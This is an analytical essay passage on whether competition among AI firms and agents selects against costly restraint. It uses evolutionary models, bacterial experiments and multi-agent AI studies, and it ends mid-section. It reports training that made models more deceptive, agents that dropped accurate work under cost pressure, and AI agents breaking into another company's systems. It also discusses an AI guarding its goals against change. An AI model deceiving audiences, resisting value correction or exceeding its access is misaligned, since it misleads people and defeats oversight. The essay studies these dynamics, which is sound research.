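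The last possibility suggests a serious objection to the whole evolutionary argument. *The Selfish Machine* cites an upper rate of one copying error per ten billion base pairs for cells like ours. At that rate, a genome of three billion pairs would pick up an error about once in every three copies. Software can be copied far more accurately. A firm can compute a fingerprint of a file and discard any copy whose fingerprint differs. With a 256-bit fingerprint, a corrupted copy would pass by chance about once in 10^77 attempts.

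An AI with a goal has a reason to protect it, because a successor with a different goal would use the firm's resources for that instead. A careful AI could therefore make exact copies of itself, check them, and refuse any change to its values. The variation that natural selection requires might then never arise.

This refutes the version of the argument in which firms all start out careful and slowly become less so through copying errors, but not the version in which firms differ from the beginning. Exact copying is perfect heredity, the case that Fisher's theorem covers, and the fittest of the original types gain share. Harris's locked copies work the same way.

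If ten firms of equal size have restraint costs of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18 per cent, and all copy themselves perfectly, the average restraint cost, weighted by size, starts at 9 per cent. It falls to about 2.3 per cent by the time the most careless firm has doubled 44 times, although no firm has changed its policy. Exact copying limits this decline, because the economy can never become more careless than its most careless founder. Restraint would be safe if every founder were careful and stayed so, but with many developers in many countries, it would be surprising if every founder were careful.

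Firms would also find it hard to run the same AI forever while their rivals improved. They could use a digital fingerprint to prove that an AI's file hasn't changed, but not that an upgraded AI has the same goals as the old one. If each upgrade has a 1 per cent chance of losing restraint, and none of regaining it, 37 per cent of AI lineages that start with restraint still have it after 100 upgrades, and fewer than 1 per cent after 500. If the chance is one in ten thousand, 95 per cent still have it after 500. Nobody knows which chance is closer for advanced AI, and it may depend on whether AI systems become better at inspecting one another than people are at inspecting them.

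An AI that protects its goals from change might still change its policies. For example, an AI that wants humans to live might conclude that filters are a poor way to help them and stop buying filters, even though its values haven't changed.

A careful firm can also lose its factories even if it guards its software perfectly. The plant with revenue of $100 million, for example, earns $5 million a year without filters and $4 million with them. A buyer that requires a 10 per cent return will pay $50 million for the plant if it plans to turn the filters off, but only $40 million if it plans to keep them running. The careless bidder wins, installs its own AI and turns the filters off, all without any copying error. A careful firm could outbid it to keep the filters running, or refuse to sell its own plants, but the money it spends or forgoes adds to its restraint cost.

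### Economies that meet the conditions

| Kind of economy | Variation in restraint | Heredity | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human managers use AI tools | Yes | Weak, because managers change policy | Mostly what managers choose |
| Humans approve every new AI copy | Yes | Strong | What the approvers look for |
| Independent AI firms keep different, fixed policies | Yes, from the start | Nearly perfect | Low restraint |
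| Independent AI firms redesign themselves for growth | Yes, renewed at each upgrade | Partial | Low restraint, mainly through redesign |
| Independent AI firms all guard the same careful policy | None | Nearly perfect | The policy they began with |

Independent firms with different, fixed policies best meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. This weakens the hope that stable goals will protect restraint, because they preserve carelessness in some firms as effectively as restraint in others. Firms that redesign themselves for growth meet the conditions less closely but could lose restraint sooner.

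Today's economy belongs mostly in the first row of the table and partly in the second. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem without measurable thresholds, and they propose assessing the whole system around a model, not just the model. Assessing the whole system seems right for firms, because the same AI could belong in any row. An economy could also leave the second row without anyone deciding it should, if the people who approve new copies stop reading the approvals they sign.

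## What competition has done to unpaid traits in AI agents and AI companies

Nobody has yet watched AI firms compete for long enough to see whether restraint disappears. But researchers have built small populations of AI agents that meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and others have given AI agents a shared resource that they could ruin. The agents solve arithmetic problems or catch simulated fish, which is very different from industrial work such as smelting steel. The experiments are still relevant to whether a trait that puts its holder at a disadvantage lasts when nobody rewards it.

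### A market that paid for wrong answers

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to natural selection in the laboratory. The experiment used populations of twenty AI agents that sold answers to arithmetic problems. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed from the others only in its system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each question. In each of 25 rounds, all twenty agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Language models do much better on such problems if they write out the working.

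An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, the researchers fined it 500 for a wrong answer and did not charge for length. In the other, they ignored mistakes and charged 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the same model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". They told neither the agents nor the rewriting model the payment rule, and gave the agents no memory or feedback, so none of them could plan to cut corners.

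Agents initially got 37 per cent of answers right and wrote about 310 tokens per answer, so an average agent in either market would lose a little over 200 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. We calculated these losses ourselves, as we did the other worked numbers below unless we name a source. The researchers ran each market ten times, along with a neutral condition that had no payments.

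| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The evolved prompts are in plain English, so their changes can be read directly. Late in the runs, agents in the market with fines had instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the market with token charges had "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs with token charges, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

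When agents are charged for tokens, accuracy is in the same position as environmental restraint. Agents use tokens to write out their working, just as companies spend money on filters, and the buyer pays the same whether or not they do. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was about as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from how the model works, not from the market. Biologists call such traits correlated, and selection on one also changes the other.

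Competition could also help environmental restraint when restraint correlates with something competition rewards. If a cleaner smelting process uses less electricity, competition over electricity bills will spread it even though nobody pays for clean air. The same competition works against filters, because pushing exhaust through them takes power.

The neutral condition matters more than its non-significant result suggests. In each round, the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose by an average of 29 percentage points. The p-value, corrected for the number of tests, was 0.117, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 12% of the time. With only ten runs, this is poor evidence that accuracy was unaffected. The rewriting model may well tend to add advice to be careful, whatever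 the market rewards.

Selection therefore can't be credited with the whole rise from 37 to 94 per cent. The fairer comparison is between 94 per cent and the neutral level of 67 per cent, a difference that was narrowly significant (p = 0.041). Pilgrim and colleagues couldn't distinguish the extra tokens used in the market with fines from neutral drift. The fall to 10 per cent is more convincing evidence of selection than the rise, because accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral level despite any drift towards care.

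The experiment used only one model and one kind of problem, after a pilot in which the researchers adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. The agents didn't trade or communicate. The researchers also didn't test a market that priced both accuracy and tokens, though most real customers weigh both in some way. A customer who got nine wrong sums out of ten would soon buy elsewhere. Customers have less reason to leave when a company drops its environmental restraint, because the people who breathe a steelworks' exhaust are mostly not the people who buy its steel.

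It also can't show whether an unpaid trait would vanish altogether. In the last round, the average agent under token charges still wrote 160 tokens for a payment of 100 units and so lost money, which suggests that selection had not finished. Because the population stayed at twenty, a successful agent could leave descendants only when another failed. That resembles competition to replace worn-out machines in an economy with no room for more, rather than a race to grow.

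### Agents that share a fishery or a battery

A wrong sum in Pilgrim's market harmed nobody else, whereas a careless AI firm damages air that other firms and people share. GovSim, which Piatti and others introduced in 2024, tests AI agents on a shared resource. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents draw on a pool of up to 100 units for at most twelve rounds. Each round, every agent privately chooses how much to take, and whatever remains doubles, up to 100. The pool collapses if it falls below 5. Starting from a full pool, five agents could each take ten units every round without depleting it, but if they take twenty each, they empty it in one round.

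Few of the models in 2024 managed this. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to models' inability to reason about the long-term consequences of what they took. Newer models have mostly overcome the problem in easy conditions.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave the fishing version of the game to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Five agents each needed seven fish a round, 35 in total, and an agent dropped out for good if it couldn't cover a shortfall from its savings. An abundant lake could supply 50 fish a round indefinitely. A tighter lake started out just as rich but declined until it could supply only 32.5, so all five agents could survive only if they saved early. The poorest lake declined to 28, too few for all five to survive whatever they did.

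In half of the runs, agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the laws that passed took effect. A run failed if the fishery collapsed early or no agent survived to the twelfth round.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) replaced the lake with a shared store of electricity. Four copies of the same model each had spare power by day and a shortage by night, and their combined demand on the store was 11 kilowatt-hours a round. The researchers varied only how fast the store refilled. They told each agent to keep its own supply going and mentioned that heavy use could reduce later capacity for everyone, but didn't ask it to cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate.

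| Study | Conditions | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Rehm | Abundant lake, no laws | 11 of 40 |
| Rehm | Abundant lake, agents make laws | 6 of 40 |
| Rehm | Lake with no slack, no laws | 32 of 40 |
| Rehm | Lake with no slack, agents make laws | 31 of 40 |
| Rehm | Lake too poor for five, no laws | 32 of 40 |
| Rehm | Lake too poor for five, agents make laws | 30 of 40 |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Store replenishes faster than demand | 0 of 30 |
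| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Demand 20% above fastest replenishment | 29 of 30 |

Failure of the electricity store means the agents ran it down to almost nothing. They could have avoided this by switching off some flexible demand or storing more of their daytime surplus.

Restraint was easy in both studies when resources were plentiful, presumably because the agents then gave up almost nothing. The 11 failures on the abundant lake are still striking, since there were comfortably more than enough fish to feed everyone. When restraint left agents with less than they needed, most groups failed, and the power to make laws hardly helped.

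Rehm found that the agents often drafted laws that would have cut demand by expelling a member, but passed only 1.6 per cent of those whose preview named that member. They passed 35 per cent of the laws that limited catches. In a separate test, voters approved one expulsion law 8 per cent of the time when the preview named a member who would be expelled immediately, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would take effect only in some later crisis. AI firms might likewise reject a proposal to close one particular firm's smelter, though the result would probably depend a lot on the ballot's wording.

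Selfishness alone doesn't explain why the AI agents drained the store. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four purely self-interested users would have kept it healthy if each valued the next round's supply at 95 per cent of the present round's. At 90 per cent, they would have depleted it about as badly as the agents did. The agents thus behaved as if they cared too little about their own future, although poor planning or a weak grasp of how the store refilled could have produced the same behaviour. Letting the models reason for longer helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite a good deal, but had no measurable effect on GPT-5.4 Mini or Grok 4.3.

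The two studies measure how much restraint some current models bring to a competition, which affects how common restraint is when selection begins. They don't test selection itself, because no agent in either study left copies of itself.

### When users copy the winners

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had twelve agents take turns giving away part of their resources, with each recipient getting twice what the donor gave up. The same two agents never met twice, so a recipient could not return the favour to its donor. But the donor could see how the recipient had treated its last partner, and something of how earlier donors had behaved. After twelve rounds the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

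Over ten generations, cooperation rose in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell slightly in all five with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in some runs before crashing. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. In the three Claude runs where cooperation rose, agents gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but this small difference at the start may have determined whether cooperation rose.

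A generous agent lost resources with each gift, but later donors could respond to its good record by giving it more, so generosity could be rewarded. The same mechanism could protect restraint. When Vallinder and Hughes let agents see only the recipient's last gift, Claude's cooperation rose less. However, Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so part of the rise may have come from the model's habits in rewriting strategies rather than from selection. Pilgrim's neutral condition addresses this kind of problem.

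Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, came closer to testing selection on environmental restraint, because their games include a resource that agents can exhaust. They asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies and told them to be either collective, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", or selfish. They then simulated 512 users, each with one model and one of the two attitudes. After playing in groups, each user was compared with another and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had earned more. A small rate of random change kept both attitudes in the population.

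In the resource game, a restrained user takes 2 units from a full pool and a greedy one takes 4. Everyone in the group can harvest whatever grows from the 2 extra units the restrained user leaves. The greedy user therefore always earns more than a restrained user in the same group, which is the free-rider problem again.

After 2,000 generations, only 19 per cent of users in groups of 64 still had the collective attitude, and the groups' earnings were 15 per cent of the way from the worst possible total to the best. In groups of four, 56 per cent had it, and earnings were 91 per cent of the way to the best total. Willis and colleagues found the same pattern in a game about paying into a common fund, where the share of users with the collective attitude ended at 11 per cent in large groups and 40 per cent in small ones.

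Small groups help restraint because chance sometimes puts restrained users together. If half the population is restrained, one in sixteen groups of four consists entirely of restrained users, and such a group does very well and attracts imitators. The chance that all 64 members of a large group are restrained is about one in 18 quintillion. All firms share one atmosphere, so the large groups are the better guide to air pollution, while the small ones might describe firms that share a lake or an aquifer.

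The figure of 56 per cent somewhat overstates the success of the collective attitude. About 84 per cent of users in the small groups ended up with Gemini, almost evenly split between the two attitudes, and in groups of four even Gemini's selfish strategies tended to keep the pool going. The result therefore partly reflects the spread of a model whose selfishness was mild. The results also depend on how strongly users respond to earnings, although larger groups did worse at every strength the researchers tried. Users also copied one another by choice, as firms copy a rival's furnace, and none of them went bankrupt.

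### Training to please an audience

A developer can also change a trait directly by training a model on whatever sells. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products, election messages for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and twenty simulated readers with different personalities chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning version. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the readers' thoughts. The researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful.

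The abstract reports that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and that a 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 per cent increase in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

Of these pairs, only the social media figures all describe the same model and training method. The sales figures both describe Llama, but the gain and the deception come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain increased deception by only 5.7 per cent. The election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

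The starting rates were also low. Qwen's 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media was a rise from 1.7 per cent of posts to 4.8 per cent, which is still serious. Llama's rate fell by 15 or 29 per cent, depending on the method.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers described by age, income and similar traits instead of by personality. Populism and deceptive marketing rose again, by 19 and 18 per cent on average. Disinformation in election messages didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The evidence that training for an audience can make a model less honest is fairly good for some kinds of dishonesty and weak for others. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so at least the commercial gain wasn't limited to simulated readers.

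An accurate agent in Pilgrim's market had to pay for extra tokens, but an honest pitch costs no more to write than a dishonest one. The honest pitch loses because a false detail can make the product sound better. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Environmental restraint could suffer similarly if firms compete to appear clean and find that making a convincing claim costs less than installing an effective filter.

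This kind of training happens only if someone chooses it, and it can be stopped. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election messages through the company's service, OpenAI's safeguards blocked the job. They met no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

### Promises that companies change

Companies that build AI have made environmental promises that the growth of their data centres has made harder to keep. Google aims to halve its emissions between 2019 and 2030, but its 2025 environmental report shows that they were 51 per cent above the 2019 level in 2024. It has also stopped claiming that its operations are carbon neutral, a claim that relied partly on buying offsets. Microsoft has promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, but it said in its 2025 sustainability report that its emissions were 23 per cent above their 2020 level, partly because of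 the expansion of AI and cloud computing. Amazon aims for net zero by 2040, but reported 6 per cent more emissions in 2024 than in 2023.

A company can miss an emissions target without giving up restraint. Google reported that emissions from its data centres' energy use fell by 12 per cent in 2024 while their electricity use grew by 27 per cent, so each unit of electricity caused about 31 per cent less emissions than the year before. Google's total emissions were still higher than in 2019 because the company had grown so much.

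AI companies have also strengthened some safety promises and weakened others. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, a condition that closely resembles the free-rider problem (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

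Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused work that summer. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Written promises are therefore an unreliable guide to what a company will do, and dropping one doesn't prove that the company has given up restraint.

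These pauses probably benefited the companies, too. A company whose AI breaks into other people's computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and regulators, so stopping to fix the problem protects the company as well as the public. A harder test would be whether companies show restraint when it protects only people with no claim on them.

A single pause also leaves a company only slightly behind. Suppose a company doubles in size every year and a two-week pause stops its growth completely. This overstates the effect, since OpenAI kept selling its existing models. The company ends up about 2.6 per cent smaller than a rival that didn't pause, and falls no further behind. If it paused for two weeks every year, however, its restraint cost would be nearly 4 per cent, and its share would fall from 50 per cent to about 24 per cent by the rival's 44th doubling.

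None of this is selection among companies, because the same companies changed their policies and stayed in business. Such changes fall outside the covariance term in the Price equation. They can also go in either direction, as Anthropic's did within about six months, whereas a bankrupt agent in Pilgrim's market could not return with a better prompt.

Competitive pressure may nevertheless reduce restraint sooner than selection would. A manager who expects to lose customers to a careless rival can drop a costly policy before losing any, and a whole industry can do so within a year. The same manager can restore the policy after a scandal, a new law or an agreement with rivals. To demonstrate selection, researchers would have to follow companies that kept different policies for years and show that the more restrained ones lost market share because of the cost. That is difficult because there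 are only a handful of AI developers, and any of them can change its policy quickly.

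## Populations that evolve to destroy what they live on

Selection against restraint is easier to observe in bacteria than in AI developers, because bacteria can divide within hours, while developers can restore a dropped policy after a scandal. Sometimes this selection does more than make restrained types rare. In what biologists call evolutionary suicide, individuals adapt in ways that drive their own population extinct, often because each gains by taking more of something they all need. The argument about restraint would describe evolutionary suicide if AI firms depended on a habitable Earth as fish depend on plankton, but they may not depend on it in that way.

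### A greedier consumer always invades

Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, model a consumer that harvests a living resource. Let N be the amount of the resource, C the number of consumers, and s the intensity with which each consumer harvests. With only one kind of consumer, the two populations change at these rates:

change in N = N·(aN/(1 + N) − d − kN) − sNC

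change in C = esNC − (m + qC)·C

In the first line, aN/(1 + N) is the resource's birth rate per head, which falls towards zero when the resource is scarce, as it might if animals struggled to find mates. Its death rate is d + kN, and the consumers take sNC. In the second line, e is the efficiency with which consumers turn food into offspring. Consumers die at a rate m + qC, where qC is the added death rate from getting in one another's way.

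Now suppose a rare mutant harvests at a different intensity, s′. While the existing consumers hold steady, their births balance their deaths, so esN = m + qC. The mutant has the same death rate, and its numbers therefore grow at the rate

es′N − (m + qC) = e(s′ − s)N

This is positive whenever s′ is larger than s, so a greedier mutant spreads no matter how little of the resource is left. Once it has replaced the earlier type, the resource settles at a lower level. A still greedier mutant can then replace that one, lowering the resource again.

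The table shows the results for one set of values (a = 1.8, d = 0.1, k = 0.8, e = 10, m = 0.1 and q = 1). These are our own numbers, as are the other worked numbers below unless we name a source. Harvesting intensity is relative to the first row, where s is 0.05.

| Harvesting intensity | Resource, as share of unharvested level | Consumers, with first row as 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 100 |
| 2 | 77% | 180 |
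| 3 | 51% | 179 |
| 3.4 | 37% | 143 |
| 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

As the consumers become greedier, their numbers first rise and then fall. The threshold is an intensity of about 3.53. Just below it, 27 per cent of the resource remains and there are about as many consumers as in the first row. Just above it, the two populations cannot both hold steady at any level, and both die out.

Parvinen and Dieckmann also studied consumers that don't interfere with one another, so that q is zero. The resource then settles at m/(es), and selection keeps favouring whichever consumer can live on the least. In the model, the population can still destroy itself, but by a different route. The numbers of consumers and resource begin to swing up and down, and once harvesting becomes too intense, both crash and neither recovers. Biologists had thought a population could not destroy itself when its evolution maximises a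 fixed quantity, as it does here.

### Why the collapse is abrupt

Populations that evolve to consume more don't always drive themselves extinct. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* (Gyllenberg and Parvinen, 2001) sets out exactly when they can, and shows that they can't in one family of models that track individuals' ages. Earlier work had established that such an extinction must be an abrupt collapse rather than a gradual decline to nothing.

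To see why, imagine a population that dwindles smoothly as its members become greedier. Near the limit, so few of them are left that a mutant lives almost as if it were alone. A mutant just past the limit is by definition unable to sustain itself even when alone, so it fails to spread, and evolution stops short of extinction. In the table, by contrast, the consumers are still numerous just before the crash and a good deal of the resource is left, so a mutant at 3.6 thrives among neighbours at 3.4 even though a population of such mutants would die.

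Trees that compete for light illustrate the smooth case. A tall tree shades its neighbours but has fewer resources left for seeds. If this competition thinned the forest badly, few trees would have neighbours to shade, and height would no longer be an advantage. Some models of sexually transmitted disease are exceptions to the rule, because in them people have as many contacts in a small population as in a large one. The evolutionary pressure on the germ therefore doesn't ease as the population shrinks, and the population can decline smoothly to zero.

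### Timid prey

Evolutionary suicide doesn't even require greed. Vitale and Kisdi (2018), in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, trace the idea to a 1994 model by Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams, in which prey die out because they become too cautious. An animal that forages less has fewer young but is also less likely to meet a predator. Each animal's risk of being eaten is

cβp/(1 + cβhn)

where c is its foraging effort, p the number of predators, n the number of prey, β the rate at which predators catch prey, and h the time that a predator needs to eat one. When prey are plentiful, most predators are busy eating. When prey are scarce, most are hunting. If cβ and h are both 1 and the prey fall from 4 to 1 per unit of area, each survivor's risk becomes two and a half times as high. This favours still more caution, which means fewer births, and eventually the population crashes.

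The crash requires predators whose numbers don't depend on this prey, for example because they mostly eat something else. If the predators ate only this prey, they would starve as it became scarce, and the risk to the remaining prey would fall. Matsuda and Abrams found that evolutionary suicide can't happen in that version of the model.

### Cheats, acid and viruses

When food runs out, cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* cooperate. Tens of thousands of them gather into a mound, where a small minority become hardy spores and most of the others die. Some mutants, called cheats, make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells. In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) mixed cheats with normal bacteria and put them through repeated cycles of starvation, germination and regrowth. Some cheats persisted, while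 others caused their own extinction.

An example with made-up numbers shows how cheats can spread through a population and drive it extinct. Suppose a mound without cheats turns 10 per cent of its cells into spores, and this percentage falls in proportion to the share of normal cells. A cheat is twice as likely as a normal cell to become a spore, and each cycle of regrowth multiplies the survivors by at most a hundred. The ratio of cheats to normal cells then doubles every cycle. If cheats begin as 1 per cent of the population, they pass 90 per cent after ten cycles. From then on, fewer than 1 per cent of cells survive each famine, so regrowth can't make up the loss, and the population shrinks while the cheats' share keeps rising.

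Natural strains, like laboratory mutants, can wreck a mound. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, starved nine natural strains of the same species together in every possible pair. Most pairs harmed each other so much that they produced fewer spores in total, and in some cases the whole population died. But the strains came from distant places, so they may seldom meet outside a laboratory.

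Other bacteria die of their own waste. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew a soil bacterium called *Paenibacillus* on glucose. As it grew, it secreted acids that lowered the pH from 7 to about 4, a thousandfold rise in acidity. Within 24 hours no living cells remained. A strong buffer, a chemical that resists changes in acidity, prevented the deaths. So did slowing the bacteria down with less sugar or with moderate doses of alcohol, salt or an antibiotic.

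They then screened 119 soil bacteria and tested those that changed the pH most. Of the 21 whose results they classified, five died in weak buffer and grew in strong buffer. Because the tested bacteria were chosen for their strong effects on pH, the proportion among soil bacteria in general is probably much lower.

These experiments don't show whether selection made the bacteria this way, because nothing evolved in the flasks. Ratzke and colleagues suggest that bacteria that quickly burn sugar outcompete more restrained ones even though the acid later kills them all, but they call this speculation.

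A 2006 experiment by Benjamin Kerr and colleagues provides evidence about selection itself. They divided *E. coli* bacteria and a virus that kills them among many small populations, and varied only how the organisms moved between them. "Rapacious" viruses displaced "prudent" ones wherever the two shared bacteria, but prudent viruses produced more offspring when they had the bacteria to themselves. Prudent viruses came to dominate when movement was restricted to nearby populations, while rapacious ones evolved when viruses could move anywhere. Later work showed that mutations in a single gene are enough to make the virus rapacious. *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology* (Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, 2007) uses the experiment as an example of a virus overexploiting its host.

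*Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* explains that in a well-mixed population, the fastest virus uses up the bacteria before its rivals can. Where mixing is poor, a slower virus leaves the bacteria around it time to multiply, so it later has more to infect. A faster virus there soon runs out of bacteria within reach.

"Prudent" may be too generous a description of these viruses, however. Bashey (2007) points out that they infected fewer hosts but did no less harm to each one. Leggett, Wild and colleagues, in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, add that a parasite can also spread little because it exploits its host so fast. Local movement therefore favours parasites that spread slowly, but these parasites don't always exploit their hosts with restraint.

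### How often it happens in nature

Rankin and colleagues distinguish a collapsing tragedy, in which selfish behaviour destroys a resource completely, from a component tragedy, in which it only reduces the resource and makes everyone worse off. They list 27 findings from studies of the two. In thirteen, there was no tragedy because something prevented it. In twelve, there was a component tragedy, such as plants growing tall at the expense of seeds. Only two involved a collapse. One was in microbes, and the other was a theoretical prediction about fish in which selection favours large but less fertile males.

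The list is not a random sample, and it probably understates collapses, since a population that destroyed itself isn't there to study. Outside the laboratory, Cape honey bee workers sometimes stop helping and lay their own eggs, which destroys their colony but not the species. North Atlantic cod collapsed because of overfishing, which didn't require the fishermen to evolve. There seems to be no undisputed case of a wild species whose own evolution drove it extinct, and one would be hard to prove, because a biologist would have to rule out climate, disease and every other cause.

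Rankin and colleagues suggest that collapses have weeded out species without defences against cheats. If so, the restraint we see in nature is partly the result of many failures. An economy that shares one planet can't rely on the same process, because it can't fail many times.

### What protects restraint

Local interaction helped the prudent viruses because greedy ones exhausted their own surroundings. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* describes the same effect in theoretical models of disease, where a deadly parasite kills off nearby hosts and is left surrounded by hosts that are already infected. The atmosphere is closer to the well-mixed case, since carbon dioxide from one chimney spreads around the world and most of the harm a careless firm causes falls on others.

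**Relatedness** protects restraint only when the benefits go mainly to an organism's relatives, who tend to share its genes. Copies of one AI are as closely related as two things can be, but the benefits of their environmental restraint would also go to rivals. In the earlier example, $1 million of filters saved an industry $5 million. A lineage that owned more than a fifth of the industry would get its money back, but its rivals would get the same cleaner air for nothing and would still grow faster.

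*Evolutionary principles and synthetic biology* reports an experiment in which this happened to a virus engineered to release an enzyme that breaks down the protective coat of bacteria. The engineered virus multiplied more than a virus without the enzyme when the two were grown separately, but less when they were grown together, because the other virus could then use the enzyme without making it.

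**Policing** can work when relatives are few. In many insect colonies, workers eat eggs that other workers lay. According to *The Limits of Our Explanation*, constant exploitation by cheats in one *Myxococcus* experiment led to a new cooperative strain that could suppress them. But policing has its own free-rider problem, because everyone prefers to leave punishment to others when it is burdensome. A bee loses nothing by eating an egg, and it gets a meal. A firm that sent inspectors to its rivals' smelters would have to pay for them alone, but a port might be able to turn away a polluter's ships cheaply.

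**Diminishing returns** limit greed when an individual can't use everything it takes. Rankin and colleagues give the example of vampire bats, which share blood with hungry neighbours because a well-fed bat gains little from keeping it. An AI firm that reinvests everything can keep using more, so diminishing returns are less likely to restrain it. It might still leave farmland alone if something else, such as a shortage of chips, stopped it from using more land.

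Their review also describes an ecological feedback that can stop a component tragedy from becoming a collapse. If fighting or overuse shrinks a population, its members meet less often and have less to gain by competing. Bacteria in Ratzke and colleagues' acid experiments behaved somewhat like this when the researchers used a moderate amount of buffer and moved a hundredth of the population to fresh food every day. A dense population poisoned itself and left few survivors. These did little harm and grew back, but in clean medium that the researchers supplied.

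### Someone else's habitat

All of these populations suffer when they destroy what they live on. In the consumer model, the growth rate esN − m − qC includes the resource, N, so the consumers starve when it runs out. But the growth rate of a careless AI firm in the basic arithmetic is just g, which does not depend on breathable air or fertile soil. If humans died out in an economy of such firms, it would be a case of one population destroying another's habitat rather than evolutionary suicide.

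*Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* describes a bacterium, *Pseudomonas veronii*, that prefers acid but makes its medium more alkaline, and can kill itself as a result. *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* also makes its medium more alkaline, but it does better there, so its growth doesn't slow when the medium becomes unfit for acid-loving neighbours. AI firms that heated rivers and dried out the land would be in much the same position as *C. ammoniagenes*, provided that their machines tolerated the result.

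The difference weakens Boudry's reassuring comparison to parasites, which rarely wipe out their hosts. A machine economy that could do without people would be more like the predators in Matsuda and Abrams's model, which have other food and therefore keep hunting the last of the prey. Selection may have weeded out species prone to destroying themselves, but it wouldn't weed out careless economies in the same way, because their carelessness wouldn't kill them.

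In the theory of evolutionary suicide, evolution stops short of a smooth extinction because selection weakens as the evolving population becomes rare. This does not necessarily protect humans, because the firms are the evolving population, and selection among them need not change at all as people become rare. Habitability could decline gradually over centuries or fail suddenly, and the theory gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

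In practice, machines and people would share some needs. Data centres need cooling, storms damage factories as well as houses, and corrosive smoke harms electronics. But the harm to machines has to be large to make much difference. If heat that ended farming and starved everyone also cut machines' growth rate by 2 per cent, firms that had grown by 20 per cent a year would still grow by 19.6 per cent.

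Even complete dependence wouldn't guarantee restraint, since the consumers in the model depend completely on their resource and still destroy it. Dependence does eventually stop the destruction, because the destroyers die or become few. If a machine economy needed the same air as people and crashed, people might survive, provided enough of the biosphere was left to recover. Damage to the biosphere would not cause such a crash in an economy without that need.

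Dividing the Earth into separate regions would therefore protect restraint less than the virus experiment suggests. A rapacious virus dies out once it has killed the bacteria around it, which leaves room for prudent viruses. But even if pollution never left the valley where it was produced, a careless firm that made its valley unlivable for humans would go on producing there, and could use its profits to buy land in the next valley. Keeping the damage local would still help people, because they could live on land held by careful firms for as long as those firms could keep it.

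## Hanson's model of competition on a space frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson asked what competition would favour among colonists who spread from star to star and can always leave a place they have used up. A careless firm that ruins its valley still has to work there, within reach of its neighbours, but on a frontier it could move on. Hanson left open what the colonists are, so his model could describe AI firms as well as people.

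### How a colony reproduces

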